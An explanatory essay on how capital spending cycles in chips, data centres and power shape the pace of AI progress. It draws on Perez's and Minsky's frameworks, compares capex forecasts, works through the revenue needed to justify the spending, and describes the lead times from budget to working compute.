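# How investment cycles affect the pace of AI progress and society's adaptation to it

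## Investment cycles and the AI spending boom

An investment cycle is a recurring rise and fall in capital expenditure (capex), which is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as factories, railways and data centres. In AI, capex goes mainly towards chips, data centres and power equipment. Progress in AI since about 2019 has depended heavily on growth in capex, because developers built better models partly by using far more computing power, which required more hardware.

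Hyperscalers, a few very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle, do most of the buying. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that those five owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Analysts use the word "hyperscaler" loosely. *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, from the cloud-spending blog Platformonomics, mocks Morgan Stanley for counting 11 and Synergy Research for counting 21. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger companies, often heavily indebted, that rent out computing power for AI.

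In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the financial data company S&P Global divides a capital spending cycle into four phases: build, stretch, overshoot and digest. Suppose that capital costs a cloud company 8% a year and a new data centre earns 20%, so companies build. Interest rates then rise and capital costs 10%, but companies still expect the next data centre to earn 14%, so they stretch. They overshoot when the next one will earn only 7%, which is less than the cost of capital. In the digest phase, they cut back and absorb the capacity they already have. Nobody can observe the return on a data centre while it is being built, so a company in overshoot may believe it is still in the build phase.

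### Perez: finance first, production later

Carlota Perez, a scholar of innovation, places such booms in a much longer sequence. Her 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, identifies five technological revolutions since the late 18th century, most recently the information revolution that began in the 1970s. Each starts with an installation period, in which investors pay for experiments with the new technology and older industries decline. The newsletter Stratechery describes this period as beginning with "irruption", when people are still looking for uses for the technology, and building to a frenzy, when speculators fund increasingly unrealistic ones. Then the bubble bursts. *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (Perez, 2012) treats the crash and the recession after it as a turning point, when companies that produce things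 take the lead from finance. In the deployment period that follows, the technology becomes normal practice across the economy.

A crash can help deployment by letting new owners buy infrastructure at a low price and charge less for its use. In a hypothetical case, investors spend $10 billion on a network and want a 10% annual return, so it must earn $1 billion a year on top of its running costs. Too few customers will pay the prices this requires, and the owner goes bankrupt. A new owner buys the network for $2 billion and needs only $200 million a year for the same return. It can cut prices steeply and serve customers who could not afford the network before, in effect at the first investors' expense.

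How well this would work for AI depends on how long the assets last. According to company remarks collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. A buyer who bought the servers cheaply after a crash would have only a few years to use them.

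Perez also does not think that good times follow a crash automatically. In *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025), she argues that the later, production-centred decades spread their benefits widely because the state gave them a direction. *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), a Financial Times column reprinted in The Irish Times, gives her examples of politicians creating antitrust agencies to restrain overly powerful companies and welfare states to soften the loss of jobs.

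The AI boom may not be a frenzy in Perez's sense, though many people who borrow her scheme suggest it is. She regards AI as the latest addition to the information revolution, which had its crashes in 2000 and 2008, and in 2012 she placed the world at the turning point. Yet the 2025 column puts AI back in a "manic installation phase", and in it Perez says, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash". Either a single revolution can have several frenzies or its turning point can last for decades, and in both cases the scheme is a poor guide to timing. It rests on five cases, and it is used here to explain how investors can lose money on a technology that succeeds.

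### Minsky: hedge, speculative and Ponzi borrowers

The American economist Hyman Minsky studied how booms make themselves fragile through debt. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) sorts borrowers by comparing the cash their business brings in with the payments they owe. For example, an imaginary neocloud has borrowed $1 billion at 8% to buy chips. This year it owes $80 million in interest and must repay $200 million of the loan.

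- With $300 million of cash coming in, it is a hedge borrower. It can pay the whole $280 million itself.
- With $120 million, it is a speculative borrower. It can pay the interest and $40 million of the repayment, but it needs new loans for the other $160 million.
- With $50 million, it is a Ponzi borrower, which in Minsky's usage need not involve fraud. It cannot even pay the interest. It borrows $200 million to replace the old debt and $30 million more to cover the interest, and ends the year owing $1,030 million.

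(At one point Minsky's text lists banks, and governments that keep rolling over their debts, as "hedge units". That contradicts the definition and looks like a slip for "speculative".)

A borrower can move from one class to the next without any change in its business. If the rate on the speculative neocloud's debt rises from 8% to 13%, its interest bill rises to $130 million, more than its $120 million of cash, and it becomes a Ponzi borrower. When many companies in that position sell assets at once to raise cash, asset prices collapse. Minsky's central claim is that long prosperity makes such a collapse more likely, because the economy gradually shifts from mostly hedge finance towards speculative and Ponzi finance. Lenders profit from inventing new kinds of debt, and after a run of repaid loans, a thinner margin of safety looks sufficient.

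In the simplest version of his model, total profits equal total investment, so companies can service their debts only as long as other companies keep investing. The AI supply chain is similar in that one company's capital spending is revenue for chipmakers and builders, which have debts and expansion plans of their own. If the largest buyers cut back, these suppliers' finances worsen through no fault of their own.

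### Three meanings of "bubble"

People who argue about an "AI bubble" often mean different things by the term. It can mean that investors have paid too much for shares or bonds, that companies have built more capacity than customers will pay for, or that the technology does not work. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

An investment bust can affect prices only. Suppose a data centre company earns $1 billion a year, its machines are fully used and its customers are happy. Investors expect earnings to grow by 40% a year and value the company at $100 billion. Earnings grow by 15% instead, and the value falls to $20 billion. Shareholders lose $80 billion, but the machines all keep running.

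Companies can overbuild even when their shares aren't overpriced and the technology works. Suppose customers in a region want 100,000 servers, and two cash-rich companies each install 100,000, hoping to win the whole market. Half the machines stand idle, though all of them work. Investors saw the duplication coming and had already marked down both companies' shares, so nobody overpaid for them.

A technology can fail without investors having overpaid or chips sitting idle. For example, a laboratory might need $1 billion to try a new way of training models. Investors give the method a one in ten chance of being worth $10 billion, so $1 billion is a fair price. The method fails, but the laboratory had rented its chips, and the owner rents them to someone else the next day.

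Some apparent disagreements shrink once the different meanings of "bubble" are separated. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, has denied that there is any AI bubble. *AI Bubble* (2026), an investor commentary, agrees with him about the technology but argues that many of the investments are probably overpriced. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that some investors were likely to lose a lot of money, which is not evidence against the technology either. A much-quoted finding from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also in The Irish Times, was that 95% of surveyed companies were getting no return from generative AI. That could mean that the tools were weak, or only that the companies had not yet learned to use them.

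The distinction matters for the pace of AI progress because a market fall, a drop in the prices of AI companies' shares or bonds, may or may not lead to an investment fall, a drop in spending on chips, data centres and research. In the sell-off of late October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion of value in a day, while the largest spenders were promising to spend more in 2027.

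### How large the boom is

The broadest recent total comes from the market research firm TrendForce. On 14 October 2026, it forecast that nine cloud companies would together spend $957 billion on capex in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). The nine are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States, and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China.

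Forecasters have had to keep raising their estimates of capital spending. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) implied growth of about 25% in 2026 for eight of the nine companies, excluding ByteDance. For all nine, TrendForce (2026) raised its growth forecast from 61% to 79% in May and to 98% by August.

Other published totals differ because they count different companies and kinds of spending. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of $828 billion. It adds up 2026 plans of $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI. This total includes SpaceX but not Oracle or the Chinese companies, and it uses the top of every range. Without SpaceX the sum is $740 billion, the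 upper end of the range that Fitzgerald gives for the other four. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* and Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart of past spending and analysts' average forecasts, provide two more estimates for comparison.

| Source | Companies | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrendForce, in EconoTimes | Five US and four Chinese | about $465 billion (implied) | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |
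| Quiroz-Gutierrez | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX | – | up to $828 billion | – |
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | – | $720–740 billion | about $1 trillion "seems likely" |
| Epoch AI | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle | nearly $500 billion | $770 billion if the trend continues | – |
| Vanguard | Hyperscalers, unnamed | $416 billion | $777 billion | about $1.1 trillion |

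In the table, Epoch AI's 2025 spending total for five companies is higher than the total implied by TrendForce's figures for nine. Different definitions of spending probably explain much of this gap. Epoch AI counts cash payments and new finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. If a company signs a finance lease on a $10 billion data centre, Epoch AI's total immediately rises by roughly that amount, while a cash-only total barely changes. The companies' own capex figures also differ in what they include. Microsoft counts new finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for, while Alphabet and Oracle count only cash payments. Their financial years also end in different months.

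Spending figures also overstate how much computing power is being added. TrendForce said it raised its 2027 forecast because servers cost more, shortages have made components more expensive, and suppliers want payment in advance, none of which increases the number of servers. It expects revenue from AI servers to rise by more than 90% in 2027 but shipments by only about 36%, so the average server would bring in roughly 40% more, partly because newer systems are more powerful and partly because memory chips have become so expensive. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) put memory at 47% of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure is hard to believe because, applied to capex of $1.5 trillion, it implies about $1 trillion for memory alone, while TrendForce values all the servers sold worldwide that year, including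 their processors, at roughly $1.1 trillion. Memory's share is surely rising, though, so doubling spending buys much less than twice the capacity.

Spending on this scale has grown faster than the cash that pays for it. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to early 2026, operating cash at the five largest hyperscalers grew by about 23% a year and cash capex by about 70%. Those trends would bring their combined free cash flow to zero around the third quarter of 2026. Of the five companies that Quiroz-Gutierrez covers, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX had negative free cash flow in that quarter, and only Microsoft did not. Profits have held up because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its life. If a company pays $60 billion for servers with a six-year life, the cash is gone at once, but profit falls by only $10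 billion a year.

Minsky's test for a Ponzi borrower is whether cash from the business covers the company's existing debts, so a company can have negative free cash flow without being one. A hyperscaler that ran short of cash could stop building and pay its lenders, but an indebted neocloud would be less able to do this. S&P Global reaches a similar view of the whole boom. It finds that investment is higher relative to depreciation than at the dot-com peak, but that the financing is not yet as fragile. It considers the main risk to be the shift from cash to debt before returns arrive.

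Even without a crash, the growth may not last. The forecasts in Vanguard's chart level off after 2027, at between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. AI developers are used to annual growth of 70%, so flat spending would be a large change for them, even at that level.

### From expectations to adaptation

Investors and executives commit money to AI based on what they expect it to earn. After a delay, this money turns into computing power, which developers use to make more capable models. Developers release the models to earn revenue, and firms, workers and governments adapt to them. Each step also changes the expectations that drive investment. When financing becomes more expensive, investors demand a higher return. A late data centre delays revenue, and a strong or disappointing model changes the forecasts. Sales after release show whether those forecasts were accurate, and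 the speed of adaptation limits how large the sales can become.

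## How forecasts of AI progress justify the spending

Much of the income that executives expect from a new data centre depends on things that AI models cannot do yet. They have to guess which tasks future models will handle, what customers will pay for this work, how much of that money their company will get, and how soon.

The guess about the size of the market can matter more than the others. In September 2026 Pat Grady, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, briefed a college's investment committee on AI. *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Grady measures the opportunity against a services market of $10 trillion to $20 trillion, not the $650 billion software market. A company expecting to win 2% of its market would forecast $13 billion in sales on the software measure and at least $200 billion on the services measure. The larger forecast assumes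 that AI will do work that people do now, and it could justify a budget about 15 times as large.

### The revenue that one year of spending requires

The calculation for 2026 can start from $750 billion, the rough figure for hyperscalers' data centre spending in *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026). (David Cahn, an investor at Sequoia, has published versions of this calculation since 2023.) The assumptions here are that everything the money buys lasts five years, that investors want a 15% annual return because the projects are risky, and that running costs such as electricity and staff take half of all sales.

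1. Recovering the $750 billion in equal parts takes $150 billion a year, with nothing for investors.
2. Paying investors 15% as well works like a mortgage with equal yearly payments. The payment is 750 × 0.15 / (1 − 1.15⁻⁵), or about $224 billion.
3. Only half of sales are left after running costs, so the companies need about $447 billion in sales every year for five years.

Changing the assumptions gives these yearly sales requirements, with running costs still at half of sales:

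| Useful life | 10% return | 15% return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | $603 billion | $657 billion |
| 4 years | $473 billion | $525 billion |
| 5 years | $396 billion | $447 billion |
| 6 years | $344 billion | $396 billion |

Useful life matters more than the required return. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* reported that the investor Harris Kupperman first estimated that the industry needed $160 billion a year to break even on its 2025 spending, then doubled the figure to at least $320 billion because he thought data centres would become obsolete sooner. Buildings outlast chips, which lowers the requirement. If a third of the $750 billion buys buildings that last 20 years, the requirement at a 15% return falls from $447 billion to about $380 billion.

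Cahn's own method is simpler. He doubles the $750 billion to allow for a 50% margin and gets $1.5 trillion in sales over the equipment's lifetime. Over five years that is $300 billion a year, which is lower than $447 billion because it doesn't include a return to investors for waiting to be repaid.

Only money from end customers should count towards these totals. If a law firm pays an AI developer $100 and the developer pays a cloud company $60 for computing power, the two companies report $160 of revenue between them, but only $100 came from an end customer.

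Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* puts direct AI revenue at $40 billion to $60 billion in 2025. It had reached $100 billion by September 2026, according to investors whose podcast Dong Jing (董静) summarised in *顶尖风投谈“AI改变投资逻辑”*. So AI revenue would have to more than quadruple to support 2026's spending alone, and each later year's spending would require additional revenue. If the companies spent $1 trillion a year for five years, they would need about $3 trillion in annual sales by the fifth year.

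Vicky Redwood, chief economic adviser at the research firm Capital Economics, made a similar estimate in November 2026. She calculated that AI revenue from outside customers must grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the spending, as Ma (2026) reported in *Stocks will drop further as AI investment slows next year*. That is about 78% a year for four years. Revenue has recently grown faster than that, but from a small base. Redwood thinks tenfold growth is possible only if AI displaces businesses and workers far more quickly than it has so far. She doesn't expect this, so she forecasts that investment will fall in 2028, even though she expects AI to raise US productivity by about 1% a year.

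The essay *the biggest bet in history*, on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the hardware five hyperscalers will own after 2027 must bring in about $670 billion a year after running costs. That is about 8% of the $8.5 trillion that US employers pay for work AI could help with. If customers pay a third of what they save, they would have to save 24% of those wages. A third is high by historical standards, since the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value they created. The comparison overstates the difficulty in one respect, because it counts only American wages and the companies sell worldwide.

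### Cahn's case that only AGI would pay

In the second half of 2025, AI companies and their backers were talking about building 100 or even 250 gigawatts of data centres. In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, Cahn argued that only artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, could justify investment on that scale. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites estimates of $10 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, so 100 gigawatts would cost $1 trillion to $4 trillion. On the assumptions used above, that investment would need $600 billion to $2.4 trillion in annual sales.

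Cahn's argument is based on what he calls the market-implied probability of AGI. Suppose a $100 billion data centre would generate earnings worth $60 billion today without AGI, or $500 billion with it. Building it breaks even if the chance of AGI is about 9%, so a company that goes ahead is acting as if the odds are at least that good. Cahn thought the odds implied by spending were rising in 2025 while leading researchers were lowering theirs, partly because GPT-5 had seemed only a small advance.

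Cahn's reading of the science has held up poorly. By July 2026 he was attributing faster capex growth to AI agents that could carry out long tasks, and he saw a clearer path to revenue in AI coding. Anthropic's annualised revenue (the latest month's multiplied by 12) was rumoured to be $60 billion, up from just over $5 billion when he made the AGI argument.

His arithmetic has held up better. Sequoia now believes that AGI arrived in November 2025, according to Beliūnas. If that date is right, a year of AGI has not brought in enough revenue to cover the spending. Investors therefore need AI to do trillions of dollars' worth of work that customers will pay for, whether or not people call it AGI.

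### Racing, keeping options open and buying progress

Companies also build for reasons that a simple revenue forecast leaves out, such as the fear of losing a market in which the winner takes most of the profit. If five companies compete for a prize of $300 billion and each has a one in five chance of winning, each can justify spending $60 billion, and together they spend the whole prize. If each thinks its own chance is 40%, each can justify $120 billion, and together they spend $600 billion, twice the value of the prize. Companies can therefore overspend even when they are right about AI, if they overestimate their own chances of winning.

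Racing to build the best AI model is worth the spending only if the winner can keep its lead. *The biggest bet in history* estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about eight months behind the best models and sell at a twentieth of the price. This limits what the winner can charge, because some customers can wait eight months for a cheaper model that is as good.

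Another motive is to have capacity ready in case of a breakthrough. Wachter and Wachter formalise this. Companies must order hardware before they know whether AI will become much more productive next year, so the chance of a breakthrough multiplies the expected return on extra capital by

Ω = (1 − p) + p·e^((1−α)ξ)

Here p is the probability of a breakthrough, α is capital's share of output (one third in the model), and e^ξ is the factor by which a breakthrough raises productivity (2.7). With p at 50%, Ω is about 1.47. The best amount of capital rises by a factor of Ω^(1/(1−α)), which is a 78% increase, from $1.67 trillion to $2.97 trillion. A company could be right to build that much even though there is a 50% chance that it will turn out to be too much. Cahn points out that holding spare chips while waiting is also costly because they lose value quickly.

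Scaling laws give investors a third reason to spend. These laws describe a measured pattern: a model's prediction errors fall by a predictable amount as developers add computing power and data. On the podcast that Dong summarised, David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) said that, for the first time in his career, putting more capital into a company directly compounds its advantage. A software start-up with too much money might hire 1,000 people and slow itself down, whereas an AI company can buy computing power and improve its product. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. It describes developers as betting that computing power will stay important, and considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue or accelerate. Scaling laws also don't predict sales, since fewer errors might open up a new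 market or might make no difference that customers would pay for.

### Forecasts that help fulfil themselves

A forecast of AI progress can help bring about that progress. If investors value a laboratory at $100 billion, it can sell new shares worth a tenth of that and buy $10 billion of computing power. If optimism doubles the valuation, selling the same proportion pays for $20 billion of computing power. The laboratory then trains a better model, which appears to confirm the forecast. Valuations can change abruptly. Beliūnas reports that in seven recent Sequoia deals, start-ups' valuations rose about 31-fold on average within a month.

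Demand is harder to create in this way. In the 1990s, telecom companies laid fibre-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was growing tenfold every year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who noticed the mistake at the time, told Transformer that traffic was only doubling each year. Over three years, tenfold growth would have multiplied traffic by 1,000, while doubling multiplied it by eight, and laying more cable could not create the missing demand.

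The loop can also run in reverse. If nervous investors want a return of 20% instead of 15%, the $750 billion of spending needs about $502 billion in yearly sales instead of $447 billion, even though the technology hasn't changed. Companies cancel the projects that they no longer expect to earn enough. Developers then have less computing power than they planned, their models improve more slowly, and forecasts fall again.

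Part of this reversal began in autumn 2026. In September, The Information's *Wall Street and Silicon Valley Split Over AI's Price Tag* reported that stock market worries had delayed several medium-sized share listings. *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026) attributed November's falling prices to momentum investors, who rely on the next buyer to push prices higher. When no next buyer appears, prices fall quickly. But falling share prices had not yet stopped AI from improving, and Cahn saw its abilities "jumping upwards" in chip design and hardware engineering.

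### What economic models say about the right amount

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how much an economy should invest in AI. In its first module, investment pays for hardware and research, which increase "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The second module converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can automate. In the third, automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. A benevolent planner chooses saving and investment to give people the most valuable consumption over time.

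Under some settings, this feedback accelerates growth, which gives the planner reason to invest more. Epoch AI expects the planner to invest more moderately when unsure what AI will be able to do. The model can also include a short-sighted planner who ignores some of the wider benefits of research and so invests too little.

A planner's best choice may be bad for shareholders. A planner would spend $100 billion to produce $300 billion of benefits, but if the sellers collect only $80 billion of those benefits, they lose $20 billion. *GATE* leaves out the structure of markets, so it cannot show how the benefits would be divided. It also assumes that enough effective compute will automate the tasks, which is much of what optimists and sceptics disagree about.

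Wachter and Wachter do the reverse and infer companies' beliefs from their spending. Five hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced the 25% of value their equipment loses each year, they owned about $620 billion of equipment. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent about $2.45 trillion, including estimates for 2026 and 2027. This is enough to replace worn-out equipment and expand the stock to 2.7 times its old size. In the model, the amount of equipment companies want is proportional to its productivity, so the spending breaks even only if productivity has also risen 2.7-fold.

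Such a jump would add about five percentage points to cumulative US economic growth by 2030. The economist Daron Acemoglu, working from the tasks AI can do, estimated a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years. But the five-point figure measures managers' confidence, so using it to prove that the spending is justified would be circular. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that a bubble or a race would make the figure too high.

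The model also implies that, without another breakthrough, replacing old equipment will eventually cost about $441 billion a year, less than half of the spending estimated for 2027. Spending could therefore fall steeply even if managers have been right so far.

### What interest rates and bond yields say

Bond prices offer evidence from people who did not make the spending decisions. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that transformative AI should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation) whether it goes well or badly. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings. A simple version of the relationship is

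r ≈ ρ + γg + x − u

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, x is the yearly chance of catastrophe or complete abundance, and u is the effect of saving as a precaution against uncertainty. With γ at 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% a year would add 16 percentage points to the interest rate.

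Chow and colleagues support the theory by comparing countries. Medium-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect more growth and where more growth follows. Their original essay concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI in the next 30 years. The 30-year real yield on US government bonds was still only about 2.7% in May 2026.

The main objection is that investors who think AI might make them rich or might ruin them may save more as a precaution, which would hold interest rates down. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth reaches about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. A low rate can therefore mean either that investors doubt AI will transform the economy or that they believe it will and are frightened.

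*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines changes in yields instead of their level. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. It compares yields around those dates with yields at other times and tests whether chance could explain the difference. It also sorts the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for AGI earlier or later.

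Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around AI releases that brought the expected date of AGI closer, although simple theory predicts that news of faster growth will raise yields. Under a standard model, the fall implies that the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points.

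Other explanations fit the same data. AI might enrich people who save a lot and buy safe bonds. Kung and Paron question the pessimistic reading in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Andrews and Farboodi attribute to Kung and colleagues the idea that good AI news makes government debt safer by improving the government's finances. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) further complicates the interpretation by finding that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones.

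Andrews and Farboodi show that bond investors react to AI news, but their data cannot identify what those investors believe. Bond yields also do not show whether the hyperscalers will recover their money.

### How the forecasts have fared

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

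Revenue has also been catching up with the requirement. In 2025 Cahn calculated that a year's spending needed $840 billion in lifetime sales, about 49 times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which was then about $17 billion. In July 2026 the requirement was $1.5 trillion, or 15 times Todd's $100 billion. This is probably the best evidence that the spending is still connected to demand, although one exceptional year is little basis for predicting the next four.

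In an outlook that Sequoia published, Cahn predicted that 2026 would be a year of delays because the supply chain had not grown fast enough to meet demand. Spending accelerated instead, but shortages did raise the cost of memory and construction.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, imagined that in 2026 a leading AI company would be worth $1 trillion and data centre investment would reach $500 billion a year, supported by only $26 billion in revenue. Critics replied that investors were treating AI as a valuable product like the search engine, not as something that would transform the world. They argued that OpenAI's valuation, about four times Anthropic's, made sense if investors were paying for ChatGPT's brand and users, but not if they were paying for a chance at AGI. The critics expected a market downturn to force developers to chase profits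 within 12 to 18 months, which would pull talent away from AI research and slow progress.

Investment passed the scenario's figure, and Anthropic's rumoured revenue alone was more than double the $26 billion. Coding, which is central to AI research, became one of the clearest ways to earn money from AI. The critics had expected the money to come from work such as customer service, which calls for different skills, so they underestimated how well research and profit would fit together. Their claim about what a downturn would do is still open, because share prices fell only near the end of the period.

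### A rational bet or overinvestment

Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, argues that this boom differs from the fibre boom because customers buy nearly every AI chip before it is made. During the fibre boom, telecom companies laid much of their cable on speculation and left it unused. Dong reports in *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建* that suppliers have filled their order books for key components up to 2028, and that prices for AI chips, which normally only fall, have recovered. The largest buyers also have profitable businesses that could absorb some losses from a failed long-shot investment.

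Chip orders are weaker evidence than they look, though, because many of the buyers are the companies whose forecasts are in question. A hyperscaler's order reflects what it expects to sell, which may differ from what a law firm or hospital will pay in 2029. Casado was also speaking at the launch of an a16z fund that invests in AI infrastructure.

The return also depends on how much of the benefit AI companies can keep. If AI saves customers $3 trillion a year by 2030 and AI companies keep a third, they collect $1 trillion a year, ten times their 2026 revenue. If competition cuts their share to a tenth, they collect $300 billion, less than the $447 billion a year that 2026's spending alone requires.

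## How money becomes computing power

After a company approves the budget for a data centre, it usually waits years before the chips inside are running. Because of this delay, called the lead time, the computing power ("compute") that AI developers have today depends on decisions that investors and executives made in an earlier phase of the cycle.

### From budget to working chip

Suppose a cloud company approves a new campus in January 2027. The campus will draw one gigawatt of electricity, enough for about 750,000 US homes.

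The company first needs the money. S&P Global Ratings expects all six of the hyperscalers it studied to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, as Gibson reported in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026). The hyperscalers cover the shortfall with debt, new shares, leases and joint ventures. JPMorgan forecasts that AI companies will sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026. JPMorgan expects much of the money raised in 2027 to pay for projects in 2028, according to a report on China National Radio's website, so companies can raise money about a year before the work it funds.

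Electricity often takes longest to secure. US power plants that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. A data centre does not always need a new plant, but its developer typically asks for power within one or two years. Mercer (2026), in *Why some data centers wait years for electricity*, puts the wait for new grid infrastructure at five to 15 years. The United States has enough electricity overall, as Gillett argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (2026), but utilities struggle to deliver it where data centres need it. Some offer provisional connections that let them cut the supply when the grid is under strain.

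The site also needs large transformers, which lower the voltage of electricity from long-distance power lines. These take 128 weeks on average from order to delivery, according to a survey in Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). Some developers therefore order power equipment before they have a customer. Chevron ordered seven gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft.

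A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Build times for the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* ranged from one year to 3.6 years. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show work on the land, so these figures exclude the time a company spends finding a site and negotiating for power.

Dell sold $16.4 billion of AI servers in the quarter that ended in July 2026 and still had $95 billion of unfilled orders, EconoTimes reports. At that pace, it would need about 17 months to fill those orders.

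The last step is installation. Epoch AI allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which covers fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. The work goes faster if the building is ready. CoreWeave needed about three months from delivery to first revenue in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. But in October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned of chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" for lack of buildings with power and cooling (quoted in Tunguz, *What if we run out of capacity*).

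Many of these steps overlap. If the imaginary company starts building and orders its transformers in January 2027, the building could be ready in early 2029, but the transformers would not arrive until mid-2029. The company could order the servers as late as the second half of 2027 without delaying the project. Many real projects will take longer or never open. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of planned capacity to come online, and attributes the shortfall to local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment.

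### Do longer lead times slow growth?

Edelman and Ho argued in 2025 that lead times would slow the growth of compute even if investors had plenty of money. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, they estimated how long an AI developer has to wait at each scale of investment:

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
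| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new advanced chip factory built | 4–5 years |

Their best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. (Later in the essay they write as if the figure were eight months, and allow that it might be only four.)

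The second part of the argument is that investors are cautious because nobody knows what a thousandfold expansion would earn. They pay for a tenfold expansion, wait to see what it earns, and then decide on the next. If the first expansion takes one year, the second two and the third three, compute grows tenfold in the first year, about 3.2-fold a year during the second expansion, and about 2.2-fold a year during the third. In 2025, OpenAI had a stock of compute worth roughly $15 billion, which was growing 2.2-fold a year. That trend would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho's adjustment for lead times delays this to about 2035.

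The argument depends on investors waiting to see returns before they fund more data centres. Suppose a company instead orders data centres in 2026, 2027 and 2028, each twice as large as the last, and each takes three years to build. They open in 2029, 2030 and 2031, so capacity grows as fast as it would with a one-year lead time but arrives two years later. Edelman and Ho acknowledge that investors might find ways to judge returns before a model is on sale. They also point out that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, which shows that lead times can shrink.

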